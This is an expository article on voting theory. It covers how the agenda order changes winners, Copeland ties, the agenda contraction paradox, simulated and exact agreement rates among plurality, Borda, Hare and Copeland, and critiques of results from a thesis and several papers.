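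With an odd number of voters, the order can change the winner exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner beats every opponent, so it wins under any order. Without one, any candidate w who wins under some order loses to some other candidate x in a pairwise vote. If w and x meet in the first contest, w is eliminated and someone else wins. *Dealing with incomplete agents' preferences and an uncertain agenda* (2009) defines a Condorcet winner as a candidate who wins whatever the order.

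Without a Condorcet winner, at least three candidates can win, depending on the order of votes. If w wins under some order, a chain of victories leads from w to every other candidate, because each loser lost either to w or to someone who later lost, and so on up to w. Conversely, any candidate with a chain of victories to everyone else wins under some order. Since there is no Condorcet winner, any possible winner w loses to some candidate x. Because x beats w and w has a chain to everyone else, x has one too and can also win. Every possible winner therefore loses to another possible winner, which requires at least three of them, since a candidate can't lose to itself and two candidates can't beat each other.

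The possible winners form a set called the top cycle. Bredereck and colleagues credit this result to Miller and add a method for finding an order that makes a given member p win. The members of the top cycle can always form a ring in which each beats the next. The order starts with the member just before p and goes backwards around the ring, ending with p, so each new member beats the current winner. The other candidates lose to every member of the ring, so they can enter anywhere.

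Entering later never hurts a candidate. Suppose p wins under some order and then swaps places with the next candidate, y. In the old order, p beat both the incumbent and y. In the new order, the incumbent and y meet first, p beats the winner, and the remaining contests are unchanged.

The possible winners aren't all equally likely to win, though. Suppose a beats b and c, b beats c and d, c beats d, and d beats a. Of the 24 possible orders, a wins in 10, b and d in 6 each, and c in 2. Candidate d beats only a, but wins whenever it enters last because a always wins among the other three. Copeland ties a and b, with two wins each, so sequential voting in a random order elects a candidate outside that tie a third of the time.

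### How often the order matters

Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari collect limiting formulas in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*. These formulas imply that, in very large IC electorates, the order of votes can change the winner in 8.8% of elections with three candidates, 17.5% with four, 25.1% with five and 31.5% with six. The rates keep rising because, as they also prove, the chance of a Condorcet winner in the limit falls with every added candidate.

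These are the elections in which changing the order could change the winner, but two orders picked at random often produce the same one. In a three-candidate cycle, they produce different winners two-thirds of the time, which amounts to 5.8% of all large three-candidate IC elections. With four candidates, two random orders produce different winners in about 12% of all large IC elections.

With an even number of voters, whether the order matters depends on how ties are broken. If the incumbent survives a tie, the order still matters exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, because any candidate can then be eliminated by being placed second, behind someone they can't beat. But there may now be only two possible winners, as when a and b tie and both beat c. If a fixed priority list breaks ties instead, every tie becomes a win for one of the candidates, and the argument for odd electorates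 applies to the resulting contests. When the incumbent survives ties, going from 101 voters to 100 roughly doubles how often the order matters with three candidates, because Condorcet winners are rarer in even electorates.

Bredereck and colleagues also checked real preferences, using the 135 profiles in PrefLib, an online library of preference data, that had complete rankings and an odd number of voters. For each profile, they calculated the share of losing candidates who could have won under a different order of votes. Among the 108 profiles with three or four candidates, the average share was 0.000. A single profile without a Condorcet winner would have raised it to at least 0.006, so all 108 must have had one. IC would have produced between 11 and 14 profiles without a Condorcet winner. Among the 27 larger profiles, most of them with dozens of candidates, 3.5% of the losers could have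 won.

The successive procedure, common in continental Europe, is less robust. Members consider the proposals one at a time and adopt the first that a majority ranks above all those still to come. A Condorcet winner is certain to win only if it is considered last or second to last. In the same 108 elections, all of which had a Condorcet winner, an average of 15.7% of the losing candidates could have won under a suitable order.

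### Why Copeland ties

With an odd number of voters, every contest has one winner, so the Copeland scores add up to the number of contests, m(m−1)/2. A Condorcet winner has m−1 wins.

- With three candidates, there are three wins to share. If nobody has two, everybody has one, and all three tie.
- With four candidates, there are six wins. If nobody has three and only one candidate has two, the total is at most 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5, which is too few. At least two candidates must therefore tie on two wins. The only possible scores are 2, 2, 2, 0 and 2, 2, 1, 1.
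- With five candidates, there are ten wins. One candidate can have three while the others have 2, 2, 2 and 1, so Copeland can at last name a single winner without a Condorcet winner.

With five candidates, sequential pairwise voting can elect the candidate with the fewest wins while Copeland elects the one with the most. This happens if a beats b, c and d; b, c and d form a cycle and all beat e; and e beats a. Copeland elects a alone, with three wins. Sequential pairwise voting in alphabetical order elects e, with one win, because a beats b, c and d in turn and then loses to e. If coin tosses decided the ten contests, 280 of the 704 patterns of results without a Condorcet winner, or 40%, would have a single Copeland winner. The share under IC will differ because its contests are correlated.

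With four candidates and a large IC electorate, 82.5% of elections have a Condorcet winner. Majority preferences are fully transitive in 74.0% of elections, and in another 8.5% the Condorcet winner beats three candidates who form a cycle. Reversing every ballot in the second case produces a cycle of three candidates who all beat the fourth. IC makes a profile and its reversal equally likely, so Copeland ends in a three-way tie in 8.5% of elections. The remaining 9% end in a two-way tie.

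With three candidates and odd n, how often Copeland and sequential pairwise voting disagree depends on how a program handles these ties. Suppose the candidates enter in alphabetical order, so that c wins every cycle. If the program breaks Copeland's ties alphabetically, it picks a, and the rules disagree on every cycle, which is 8.8% of large IC elections. If it breaks them at random, the rules disagree on 5.8% of these elections. If it breaks them in reverse alphabetical order, the rules never disagree.

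### More voters do not remove Copeland's ties

Under most rules, ties become rare as the electorate grows. In *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?*, Xia (2020) proved how fast this happens under IC for a wide range of rules, largely answering a question Marchant posed in 2001. For plurality, Borda, Hare and several others, the chance of a tie shrinks like 1/√n whenever a tie is possible, so quadrupling the electorate halves it. Under Copeland, the chance of a tie does not shrink towards zero.

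Borda scores illustrate why the chance of a tie shrinks like 1/√n. In an IC election with n voters, the gap between two candidates' Borda scores is typically of order √n points. A tie requires the gap to be exactly zero, which is one of roughly √n plausible values. A three-way tie requires two gaps to be zero at once, so its chance shrinks like 1/n.

Copeland scores do not spread out in this way, because a candidate's score depends only on who wins each contest and lies between 0 and m−1 however many people vote. A majority cycle of three remains a tie whether the margins are one vote or a million. But some Copeland ties become rare as n grows. In a four-candidate election, all four can tie only if each has 1.5 points, which requires at least two tied contests. The chance of this shrinks like 1/n when n is even and is zero when n is odd.

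Xia checked the theory by simulating IC elections with four candidates and 20 to 200 voters, drawing 100,000 profiles for each setting. As the number of voters grew, the share of ties stayed roughly constant under Copeland and fell at the predicted rate under the other rules. Under Hare, a profile counted as tied if different ways of breaking ties during the eliminations led to different winners.

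On real preferences, Copeland rarely tied. Among 307 PrefLib profiles with complete rankings, the percentages that ended in a tie were:

| Rule | Tied profiles |
|---|---|
| Borda | 1.6% |
| Copeland | 2.6% |
| Plurality | 4.6% |
| Hare | 7.5% |
| Veto (fewest last places wins) | 31.3% |

Copeland has the most ties in the simulations but the second fewest here, while Borda has the fewest in both. Borda ties in five profiles here and Copeland in eight, so their order means little. Most of the veto ties come from profiles with more candidates than voters, where several candidates often receive no last-place votes. Xia warns against applying these percentages to presidential elections.

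The constant rate of Copeland ties depends on the fact that under IC no candidate has an advantage before the votes are drawn. Xia's theorems also cover voters with different ballot distributions. If the average of those distributions has a Condorcet winner, Copeland ties become exponentially rare as voters are added. *On the Discriminative Power of Tournament Solutions* (Brandt and Seedig, 2016) describes a similar contrast for other majority-based rules. Several of them tend to exclude no candidates when every pattern of contest results is equally likely, but empirical studies have found very different results with real preferences.

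### Deleting losing candidates

Losing candidates can affect who wins. In the 55-voter election, Borda elects d by two points over e. If a, b and c withdraw, e beats d 28 to 27. Brandt, Geist and Strobel (2016), in *Analyzing the Practical Relevance of Voting Paradoxes*, call this the agenda contraction paradox. They count a profile as an instance if deleting some set of losing candidates would change the winner or the set of tied winners.

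They simulated elections under five ballot models, with 100,000 or a million profiles at each point. Besides Borda and Copeland, they tested three other rules that always elect a Condorcet winner. MaxiMin elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. Young's rule elects the one who becomes a Condorcet winner after removing the fewest voters, and Dodgson's the one who becomes a Condorcet winner after the fewest swaps of neighbours on the ballots. These three gave almost identical results. The table shows how often the paradox occurred under IAC:

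| Rule | 4 candidates, 1,000 voters | 4 candidates, highest rate for any electorate up to 1,000 | Up to 10 candidates, highest rate for 50 or 51 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 9% | 56% | 63% |
| MaxiMin | 16% | 21% | 59% |
| Borda | 33% | 56% | 84% |

In the first column, Copeland looks almost twice as stable as MaxiMin. Most of that advantage comes from its ties.

Suppose a rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one picks a single winner w on a profile that has none. If the number of voters is odd, some candidate x beats w head to head, so x wins when all the other candidates are removed. Such a rule therefore shows the paradox on every profile without a Condorcet winner, unless it ties. MaxiMin rarely ties in large electorates, so its rate should approach the share of profiles without a Condorcet winner. Brandt and colleagues calculated MaxiMin's exact limit as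 331/2048, or 16.2%. By this argument, that is also the chance that a very large IAC election with four candidates has no Condorcet winner.

Copeland always ties on those profiles, but only some of the ties count as failures. When the scores are 2, 2, 1, 1, the top two candidates tie. Deleting the other two changes the result to a single winner, because one of the top two beats the other. When the scores are 2, 2, 2, 0, the only loser is the candidate with no wins. Deleting that candidate leaves the other three in the same cycle and the same three-way tie, so Copeland passes. Brandt and colleagues put the share of very large IAC elections with this second pattern at about 8%. That leaves about 8% for the first pattern, close to Copeland's 9% in the table.

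Copeland avoids the paradox on half of these profiles because it leaves three candidates tied. If a chairperson or a coin toss then breaks the tie, another candidate beats the winner and the paradox returns. A rule that always declared every candidate a winner would never produce the paradox, since it would leave no losers to delete. Brandt and colleagues note that the better a rule is at selecting a small set of winners, the more exposed it is to the paradox.

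Whether the number of voters is even or odd matters a great deal for Copeland. With six candidates under IAC, the paradox occurs on 44% of profiles with 50 voters and 26% with 51, partly because Condorcet winners are rarer in even electorates. The half-points Copeland gives for pairwise ties can also produce a single winner where the rule would otherwise tie. Suppose a beats c, while b ties with both. Copeland elects a alone, with 1.5 points against 1 for b and 0.5 for c. If c is deleted, a and b tie. Under MaxiMin, a and b already tie with c present, so deleting c changes nothing. This explains how Copeland can be the most stable of the tested rules with 1,000 voters but as bad as Borda in some small even electorates, where the paradox occurs on 56% of profiles.

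IC gave the highest rates of all the ballot models, and IAC's were slightly lower. An urn model that returned each drawn ballot with ten extra copies gave rates between 4% and 23% with 1,000 voters and four candidates, depending on the rule. In the Mallows model, where each ballot is a noisy copy of one reference ranking, the paradox almost disappeared as the number of voters grew. It also disappeared in a two-dimensional spatial model, except under Borda, whose rate never fell below 20%. Brandt and colleagues suspect that Borda often misses the Condorcet winner in the spatial model, but they did not test this.

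In 314 PrefLib profiles, the paradox occurred 17 times under Borda, three times under Copeland and once under MaxiMin. A much larger data set had about 11 million four-candidate elections, each with at least 350 voters, that other researchers had built from Netflix users' film ratings. Only 54,650 of these elections, or 0.5%, had no Condorcet winner. Among those, the paradox occurred 54,620 times under Borda, 18,470 times under MaxiMin and 4,400 times under Copeland. MaxiMin shows the paradox whenever it names a single winner who is not a Condorcet winner, so it must have produced a tie in the other 36,000 or so, most likely because the two leading films tied with each other.

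### Electing the candidate who loses every contest

Brandt and colleagues also measured how often a rule elects a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest. Copeland never elects one, because a Condorcet loser has no wins. Sequential pairwise voting never does either, because a Condorcet loser is eliminated in its first contest. MaxiMin, Young's rule and Dodgson's rule can elect one. Fishburn called these three rules "dubious" extensions of Condorcet's principle because of a closely related failing.

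It hardly ever happens. The highest rate in any of their simulations was 2.2%, for MaxiMin with three voters and four candidates under IAC, and all of those cases were ties. With three voters, a cycle among a, b and c can only consist of 2-to-1 results. If d also loses to each of them by 2 to 1, all four candidates have the same worst defeat and MaxiMin ties them. This happens in 56 of the 2,600 possible lists of counts, or 2.2%. MaxiMin never elects d alone when there are only three voters.

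In very large IAC electorates with four candidates, the rate at which MaxiMin elects a Condorcet loser falls to 0.06%, although about 8% of profiles have a Condorcet loser and no Condorcet winner and so could produce this failure. The rate for Dodgson's rule never rose above about 0.01%. The simulations produced no cases with twelve or more candidates, and neither did PrefLib or the Netflix elections. Plurality, by contrast, elected a Condorcet loser in 12 of the 314 PrefLib profiles.

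## How often two rules agree: the Amsterdam experiment

Plurality, Borda and Hare can all fail to elect a Condorcet winner, so they can elect a different candidate from Copeland in more cases than sequential pairwise voting can. In *Exploratory Analysis of Similarities Between Common Social Choice Rules*, McCabe-Dansted and Slinko credit Hannu Nurmi with being the first to count, in 1987, how often pairs of rules elect the same candidate. In *A simulation-based study of proximity between voting rules* (2024), Aubin, Gannaz and colleagues extend the method to 15 rules and up to 14 candidates.

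Peek (2008) ran a much smaller experiment for *Automatic Analysis of Voting Procedures*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam. Peek drew 10,000 IC profiles for each of three, four and five candidates, with 50 voters per profile. The table gives the agreement rates for four of the rules, in percent. Peek calls Hare "STV". The last three columns correct for chance, as explained below.

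| Pair | m=3 | m=4 | m=5 | m=3, corrected | m=4, corrected | m=5, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hare–Copeland | 85.6 | 74.9 | 67.6 | 78.4 | 66.5 | 59.5 |
| Borda–Copeland | 81.3 | 75.0 | 71.8 | 72.0 | 66.7 | 64.8 |
| Borda–Hare | 75.7 | 67.7 | 61.6 | 63.5 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Plurality–Hare | 71.0 | 59.1 | 49.8 | 56.4 | 45.5 | 37.3 |
| Plurality–Borda | 70.5 | 57.6 | 49.1 | 55.8 | 43.5 | 36.3 |
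| Plurality–Copeland | 66.2 | 53.6 | 44.7 | 49.3 | 38.1 | 30.9 |

The standard error of an uncorrected rate is at most half a percentage point, so every fall along a row is real and not just sampling error. These rates are specific to IC and 50 voters. Under IAC with three candidates and a very large electorate, plurality and Borda agree 82.4% of the time, according to *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012).

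Some of the decline is bound to happen. Two rules that had nothing to do with each other would still pick the same candidate one time in m, because IC favours nobody, and that rate drops from 33% with three candidates to 20% with five. If p is the observed agreement rate, the corrected rate is

(p − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

This measure is 0 for unrelated rules and 1 for rules that always agree. For plurality and Borda with five candidates, it is (0.491 − 0.2)/0.8, or about 0.36.

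Agreement still falls in every row after the correction. It falls least between Borda and Copeland, from 72.0% to 64.8%, and the drop from four candidates to five is only a little over two standard errors. Plurality's corrected agreement with each of the other rules falls by 18 to 20 points.

### How many elections are disputed

Peek compared the rules only in pairs, so the thesis has no figure for how often all four elect the same candidate, though the pairwise rates limit what that figure could be.

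Plurality and Copeland disagree most often, choosing different winners in 33.8% of three-candidate elections. The outcomes of those elections are disputed whatever the other two rules do, so 33.8% is the lower limit on the share that are disputed.

If plurality agrees with Hare, Hare with Copeland, and Copeland with Borda, then all four rules agree. Every disputed election therefore has a disagreement in at least one of these three pairs, so the share of disputed elections can't exceed the sum of the pairs' disagreement rates. With three candidates, this upper limit is 29.0% + 14.4% + 18.7%, or about 62%. With five candidates, the sum is above 100%, so it doesn't limit the share.

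Comparing Borda with plurality as well closes the chain of rules into a loop and gives a better upper limit. If three of the four neighbouring pairs in the loop agree on an election, the fourth must agree too, so every disputed election has at least two disagreeing pairs. The share of disputed elections is therefore at most half the sum of the four pairs' disagreement rates.

| Candidates | Disputed, at least | At most, by the chain | At most, by the loop |
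|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 62% | 46% |
| 4 | 46% | 91% | 67% |
| 5 | 55% | no limit | 81% |

With five candidates, 50 voters and random ballots, the choice among these four rules affects the result in more than half of elections. Peek also tested approval voting, with each voter approving every candidate above a random cut-off on the ballot. Approval agreed with plurality in 36.3% of five-candidate elections, so when approval is included, the choice of rule affects the result in at least 63.7% of them.

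Both upper limits assume that two rules that each agree with a third also agree with each other. This holds if each rule names one winner, or if agreement requires identical sets of winners, but it can fail if sharing one winner is enough. For example, if plurality elects a, Borda ties a and b, and Copeland elects b, then Borda shares a winner with each of the other two rules, but plurality and Copeland share none. The thesis doesn't explain how ties were counted.

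### Missing the Condorcet winner

In a separate run, Peek measured Condorcet efficiency over 100,000 elections for each number of candidates from two to nine, again with 50 voters. These are percentages:

| Rule | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 100 | 79.2 | 68.1 | 59.6 | 53.2 | 48.1 | 43.5 | 40.0 |
| Borda | 100 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 90.2 | 89.7 | 89.9 | 90.3 |
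| Hare | 100 | 96.8 | 93.7 | 90.6 | 88.2 | 86.0 | 83.6 | 82.1 |

The thesis reports a standard deviation of 4.8 points for plurality's 79.2%. That is about the variation we would expect between batches of 100 elections if about 75 in each batch had a Condorcet winner, since √(0.79 × 0.21/75) is 4.7 points. The average over the whole run is accurate to about 0.15 points.

Peek attributes the declines to the number of candidates, because each candidate has a smaller initial chance of winning when there are more of them. That can't be the whole explanation, because Borda, which uses every position on every ballot, hardly changes after five candidates. How a rule uses the ballots also matters. Plurality uses only first places, and with nine candidates and 50 voters each candidate gets between five and six first places on average, so luck plays a large part in who wins. Hare uses first places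 to decide whom to eliminate, so a Condorcet winner with many second places can be eliminated early.

A rule's efficiency (E) also helps explain how often it agrees with Copeland, which the earlier formula gives as C×E + (1−C)×A. Here C is the share of profiles with a Condorcet winner, and A is the agreement rate on the remaining profiles. For 50 IC voters, a normal approximation gives C, and A can then be calculated from the efficiency and agreement results to within about two points.

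| | m=3 | m=4 | m=5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles with a Condorcet winner | 75% | 65% | 56% |
| Plurality agrees with Copeland on the rest | 27% | 27% | 26% |
| Borda agrees with Copeland on the rest | 43% | 44% | 48% |
| Hare agrees with Copeland on the rest | 52% | 40% | 38% |

Borda and Copeland agree less often as candidates are added, mainly because Condorcet winners become rarer. Borda's efficiency falls by only three points between three and five candidates, and its agreement with Copeland on profiles without a Condorcet winner, if anything, rises. Lower efficiency accounts for more than half of the drop in plurality's agreement with Copeland. Hare agrees with Copeland more often than Borda does when there are few candidates but less often when there are more, mostly because its agreement falls on profiles without a Condorcet winner.

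Peek also ran a million three-candidate elections to test scoring rules that give 1 point for a first place, λ for a second and 0 for a third. Plurality is λ = 0 and Borda is equivalent to λ = 0.5. Plurality missed 20.8% of Condorcet winners and Borda 5.9%, while λ = 1, which elects the candidate with the fewest last places, missed 26.0%. Peek concludes that Borda does best and that the results get steadily worse as λ moves away from 0.5 in either direction, but the table in the thesis shows a lower rate, 5.0%, at λ = 0.4. With a million elections, that difference is far too large to be sampling error. Ties may be responsible, since scores in steps of a half are equal more often than scores in steps of a fifth.

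### Removing tied candidates together

In Peek's program, Hare elected the Condorcet loser in 0.32% of the three-candidate elections that had one, although it is supposed never to do so. The rate fell to 0.01% with nine candidates. Plurality's rates were 1.40% with three candidates and 0.37% with nine, and Borda's were zero throughout.

Peek inspected the offending elections and traced the problem to ties for last place, because the program removed all the tied candidates at once. The thesis gives this example:

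- 2 voters with A > B > C,
- 2 voters with B > A > C,
- 3 voters with C > A > B.

A and B tie for last with two first-place votes each. The program removes both, so C wins, although C loses head to head to each of them by 4 to 3. If it removed only A, both of A's ballots would go to B, who would win 4 to 3. If it removed only B, A would win by the same score.

In *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, McCune and Wilson (2026) break elimination ties at random. Under this rule, Hare can never elect a Condorcet loser, because the winner has to beat the last remaining opponent head to head, which a Condorcet loser can't do.

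This fault accounts for all of the 0.32%. With 50 IC voters and three candidates, two candidates tie for last behind a clear leader in 9.8% of elections. In 0.24% of all elections, this tie occurs and the leader loses head-to-head to both tied candidates. About 75% of elections have a Condorcet loser, so the expected rate among those elections is 0.33%.

Such ties affect the agreement table even with 50 voters, though Peek considers them a curiosity of very small electorates. In the 9.8% of elections with such a tie, the program skips the second round, and its version of Hare elects the plurality winner. Removing one of the tied candidates at random would change the winner in about 1.8% of all three-candidate elections, each of which the table counts as an agreement between plurality and Hare. The agreement rate for these two rules should therefore be about 69.2% instead of 71.0%, and Hare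 would then agree with plurality slightly less often than Borda does.

### Fifty voters can split evenly

Under IC, 50 voters split 25 to 25 between a given pair of candidates 11.2% of the time. A tie can prevent either candidate from being a Condorcet winner, which affects several of the results.

One is the apparent strength of Borda. McCabe-Dansted and Slinko ran 10,000 five-candidate IC elections with 85 voters, an odd number, and found efficiencies of 58.7% for plurality, 84.9% for Borda and 88.7% for Hare. Peek's figures are about one point higher for plurality, two for Hare and six for Borda. (They are also close to Samuel Merrill's from 1984, except for Borda.)

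The 55-voter election from the first section suggests why. Candidate e is the Condorcet winner, beating d by 28 votes to 27, but Borda elects d. If one of the voters who prefer e to d stayed at home, the two would tie, e would no longer be a Condorcet winner, and the election would be left out of the efficiency count. Borda tends to miss Condorcet winners who win narrowly, so an even number of voters removes many of its failures. Hare is nearly four points ahead of Borda in the 85-voter elections but level with it in Peek's.

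Peek also misreads how the number of voters affects Condorcet winners. With four candidates, the share of elections with a Condorcet winner keeps rising towards a limit of 82.5% as voters are added, because tied contests become rarer. They do so slowly, which is why the share seemed to level off at around 70% in Peek's elections with 10 to 100 voters. Peek suggests instead that the mix of ballots settles down once there are enough voters. The normal approximation gives a share of 69% with 100 voters and 78% with 1,000.

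A tie also invalidates one of the thesis's smallest examples. Besides drawing random ballots, Peek searched all possible elections in order of size for the first in which two rules elect different candidates. The smallest in which plurality misses a Condorcet winner supposedly has four voters: one with a > b > c, one with b > a > c, and two with c > b > a. Plurality elects c. Candidate b beats a by 3 to 1 but ties with c, so b is the Copeland winner but not a Condorcet winner. With three candidates, a true example needs at least seven voters, because with six or fewer a sole plurality winner has at least half of the first places and no other candidate can beat it. One such election has three voters with a > b > c, two with b > a > c, and two with c > b > a. Plurality elects a, but b beats both rivals.

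Ties for first place are also common. In three-candidate IC elections with 50 voters, plurality ends in a tie 10.9% of the time, Borda about 6% and Copeland about 14%. Other researchers state how they break ties. McCabe-Dansted and Slinko use the first voter's ballot, and *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) uses a fixed order of the candidates.

Judging by Peek's results, the program probably counted at least some ties as disagreements. On three-candidate profiles without a Condorcet winner, plurality and Copeland agreed only about 27% of the time, less than the 33% expected from two unrelated rules. Plurality and Copeland are related, and breaking every tie in favour of one candidate should have raised their agreement well above 33%.

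If so, ties also contribute to the decline in agreement, because they become more frequent as candidates are added. Under plurality, they rise by about seven points, from 10.9% of elections with three candidates to roughly 18% with five. Plurality's agreement with Borda, Hare and Copeland falls by 21 or 22 points, so most of the decline must have other causes. Differences of a point or two between pairs of rules are less reliable.

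## The chance that all rules agree: exact results for three candidates

Ties distort agreement rates in a 50-voter simulation, but ties under scoring rules become rare as the electorate grows. With three candidates and a very large electorate, mathematicians can calculate many agreement rates exactly, without simulating ballots.

### Why two scoring rules are enough

Antiplurality gives one point for every place but last, so it elects the candidate with the fewest last places. With three candidates, every scoring rule is equivalent to one that gives 1 point for first place, λ for second and 0 for last, where λ is between 0 and 1. Plurality has λ = 0, Borda has λ = 1/2 and antiplurality has λ = 1.

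A candidate with F first places and S second places scores F + λS, which equals (1−λ)F + λ(F+S). F is the candidate's plurality score and F+S is the antiplurality score. Every scoring rule therefore uses a weighted average of these two scores, and a candidate who leads on both leads under every rule. So all scoring rules elect the same candidate exactly when plurality and antiplurality do.

Suppose three voters rank a > b > c, two rank b > a > c and two rank c > b > a. Plurality elects a, while antiplurality elects b, whom nobody puts last. With 1 point for first place, λ for second and 0 for last, a scores 3 + 2λ and b scores 2 + 5λ. The winner changes from a to b at λ = 1/3, so Borda, which has λ = 1/2, elects b.

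### Volumes under IAC, directions under IC

In a very large IAC electorate, the shares of voters with each of the six rankings add up to 1, and every combination of shares is equally likely. These combinations form a five-dimensional version of a triangle, and the probability of an event is the fraction of this shape's volume where the event happens. For example, the region where more than half of voters rank a > b > c is a half-scale copy of the whole shape, so the probability is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32.

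Agreement between rules takes more work. Writing abc for the share of voters with a > b > c, and so on, plurality and Borda both elect a when four inequalities hold:

- abc + acb > bac + bca (a leads b on first places)
- abc + acb > cab + cba (a leads c on first places)
- abc + 2acb + cab > bac + 2bca + cba (a leads b on Borda points)
- 2abc + acb + bac > bca + cab + 2cba (a leads c on Borda points)

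Each inequality cuts the solid along a flat face, leaving a polytope, a solid with flat sides. Ties lie on the faces, which have no volume, so tie-breaking makes no difference in the limit. One way to find the polytope's volume is to pick a corner and split the polytope into pyramids with their tips at that corner. The volume of each pyramid depends on its height and its base. The base is a polytope with one dimension fewer, so the same step can be repeated until only simple shapes are left. *Polytope volume by descent in the face lattice and applications in social choice* (Bruns and Ichim, 2018) presents a software implementation of this method. Multiplying the polytope's volume by three, because any of the three candidates could be the winner, gives the agreement rate.

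Under IC, every share is close to 1/6 in a large electorate, and the small deviations follow a multivariate normal distribution. If we subtract the average score from each candidate's score, the three results add up to zero, so we can draw them as an arrow in a plane. Three directions 120° apart represent the candidates, and the winner is the one whose direction is closest to the arrow's.

Each scoring rule has an arrow that is equally likely to point in any direction. Two rules agree when their arrows fall in the same 120° sector, and the probability of this depends only on the correlation between the arrows. For a single voter, the indicators of "a is first" and "a is not last" each have variance 2/9, and their covariance is 1/9, so the correlation between plurality and antiplurality is 1/2. Borda adds the two scores together, so its correlation with each of them is √3/2, or about 0.87.

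Mark Wilson and Geoffrey Pritchard calculated the IAC values below in *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis*. The IC values follow from a formula in Gehrlein and Fishburn's *Scoring rule sensitivity to weight selection* (1983).

| Rules | Same winner, IC | Same winner, IAC | Same full ranking, IAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality and Borda | 75.8% | 89/108 = 82.4% | 61/108 = 56.5% |
| Antiplurality and Borda | 75.8% | 1039/1512 = 68.7% | 61/108 = 56.5% |
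| Plurality and antiplurality (so all scoring rules) | 53.5% | 113/216 = 52.3% | 8/27 = 29.6% |

Full rankings agree less often than winners, partly because two unrelated rules would give the same ranking only one time in six. The first two rows have equal rates in the last column because reversing every ballot changes plurality's ranking to the reverse of antiplurality's original ranking, and also reverses Borda's ranking.

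The same reversal explains why Borda agrees with plurality more than with antiplurality under IAC. The 68.7% figure is also how often plurality and Borda agree on who comes last. Under IAC, a ranking's share of the ballots can rise far above 1/6 but can't fall below zero, so there is often a clear leader and a close contest for last place. Under IC, a share is as likely to be above 1/6 by a given amount as below it, so Borda agrees with plurality and antiplurality equally often.

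### Adding the rules that elect a Condorcet winner

Pairwise margins don't lie in the plane of the arrows, so including the Condorcet winner requires all five dimensions. The normal distribution is the same in every direction, so the probability of an event is the share of a sphere's surface where its inequalities hold. For two inequalities, an angle determines that share, which gives the arcsine formula for a Condorcet winner, but there is no such simple formula for six.

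Merlin, Tataru and Valognes (2000), in *On the likelihood of Condorcet's profiles*, solved this with a result of the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli. It gives the rate at which a region on a sphere grows or shrinks as the angles between its faces change. They began by comparing plurality with itself, where the answer was already known, then raised λ gradually for one of the two rules and added up the changes. Their results for large IC electorates break down as follows:

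| | Agree on the Condorcet winner | Agree on someone else, though there is a Condorcet winner | Agree when there is no Condorcet winner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality with itself | 69.1% | 22.2% | 8.8% | 100% |
| Plurality and Borda | 65.7% | 5.3% | 4.8% | 75.8% |
| Plurality and antiplurality | 49.9% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 53.5% |

(The paper prints 5.1% where this table has 4.8%, but its row then doesn't add up.)

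The middle row also gives the exact rate of disputed outcomes for plurality, Borda, Hare, Copeland and sequential pairwise voting. If plurality and Borda both elect the Condorcet winner, the other three rules do too. Hare can't eliminate the plurality winner in the first round, and with three candidates the second round is a head-to-head contest, which the Condorcet winner wins. If there is no Condorcet winner, Copeland ties all three candidates, which counts here as a dispute. The five rules therefore agree in 65.7% of large IC elections and disagree in 34.3%.

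Most of those disputes involve plurality, which fails to elect a Condorcet winner in 30.9% of all elections, counting those that have none. Under IAC, according to Wilson and Pritchard, plurality and Borda both elect the Condorcet winner in 81.8% of the elections that have one. That is 76.7% of all elections, so the other 23.3% are disputed.

*On the probability that all decision rules select the same winner* (Merlin, Tataru and Valognes, 2000) considers a much larger family of rules, made up of all scoring rules, their runoff versions and rules that elect the Condorcet winner. *Agreement among Voting Rules under Single-Peaked Preference Distributions* (Mousseau, Surugue and Wilczynski, 2025) reports the resulting probability that all these rules agree as 50.116% under IC. Every scoring rule elects the Condorcet winner in 49.947% of elections, which accounts for almost all of that probability.

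The other 0.17% comes from majority cycles. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Then a wins every runoff only if the opponent is always b, so all scoring rules must rank the candidates a, b, c. In that case c's victory over a is the narrowest of the three, and a rule such as MaxiMin also elects a. But Copeland still ties all three, and the winner under sequential pairwise voting still depends on the order in which candidates are compared. If the family must include those two rules, the figure is 49.9%.

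Wilson and Pritchard give 51.3% as the chance that "all common rules" agree under IAC, which is too high. All scoring rules elect the Condorcet winner in 49.7% of IAC elections, so the other 1.5% would have to come from elections with a cycle. But only 6.25% of IAC elections have a cycle, so the rules would have to agree in a quarter of them, compared with about one in fifty under IC. The mistake seems to be a multiplication by 32 at the last step. Calculating the volume directly gives 5/20736 for each combination of a cycle's direction and a winner. The six combinations add up to 0.14%, which makes the corrected figure 49.9%.

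### When every scoring rule passes over the Condorcet winner

The 1.8% in the last row of the table is the subject of the paper on Condorcet's profiles. In 1.808% of large IC elections, all scoring rules agree on a candidate, there is a Condorcet winner, and it's someone else. Warren D. Smith's 13-voter example in *Puzzle 46* is a small case:

- 5 voters with a > b > c,
- 4 voters with b > c > a,
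- 2 voters with b > a > c,
- 2 voters with c > a > b.

Candidate a beats each rival by 7 to 6. But b has more first places than a (6 against 5) and fewer last places (2 against 4), while c has the fewest first places and the most last places, so b wins for every λ. Condorcet's own 81-voter example nearly has the same property, but a and b have 11 last places each, so they tie under antiplurality.

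Such elections are rare even under IC. When all scoring rules agree and a Condorcet winner exists, they elect the Condorcet winner 96.5% of the time.

### Candidates on a line

Preferences are single-peaked when the candidates can be ordered along a line, such as left to right, and each voter's support falls on both sides of a favourite. Every voter then ranks one of the two end candidates last. With candidates a, b and c in that order, nobody ranks b last, which leaves four possible rankings. With m candidates, there are 2^(m−1) possible rankings.

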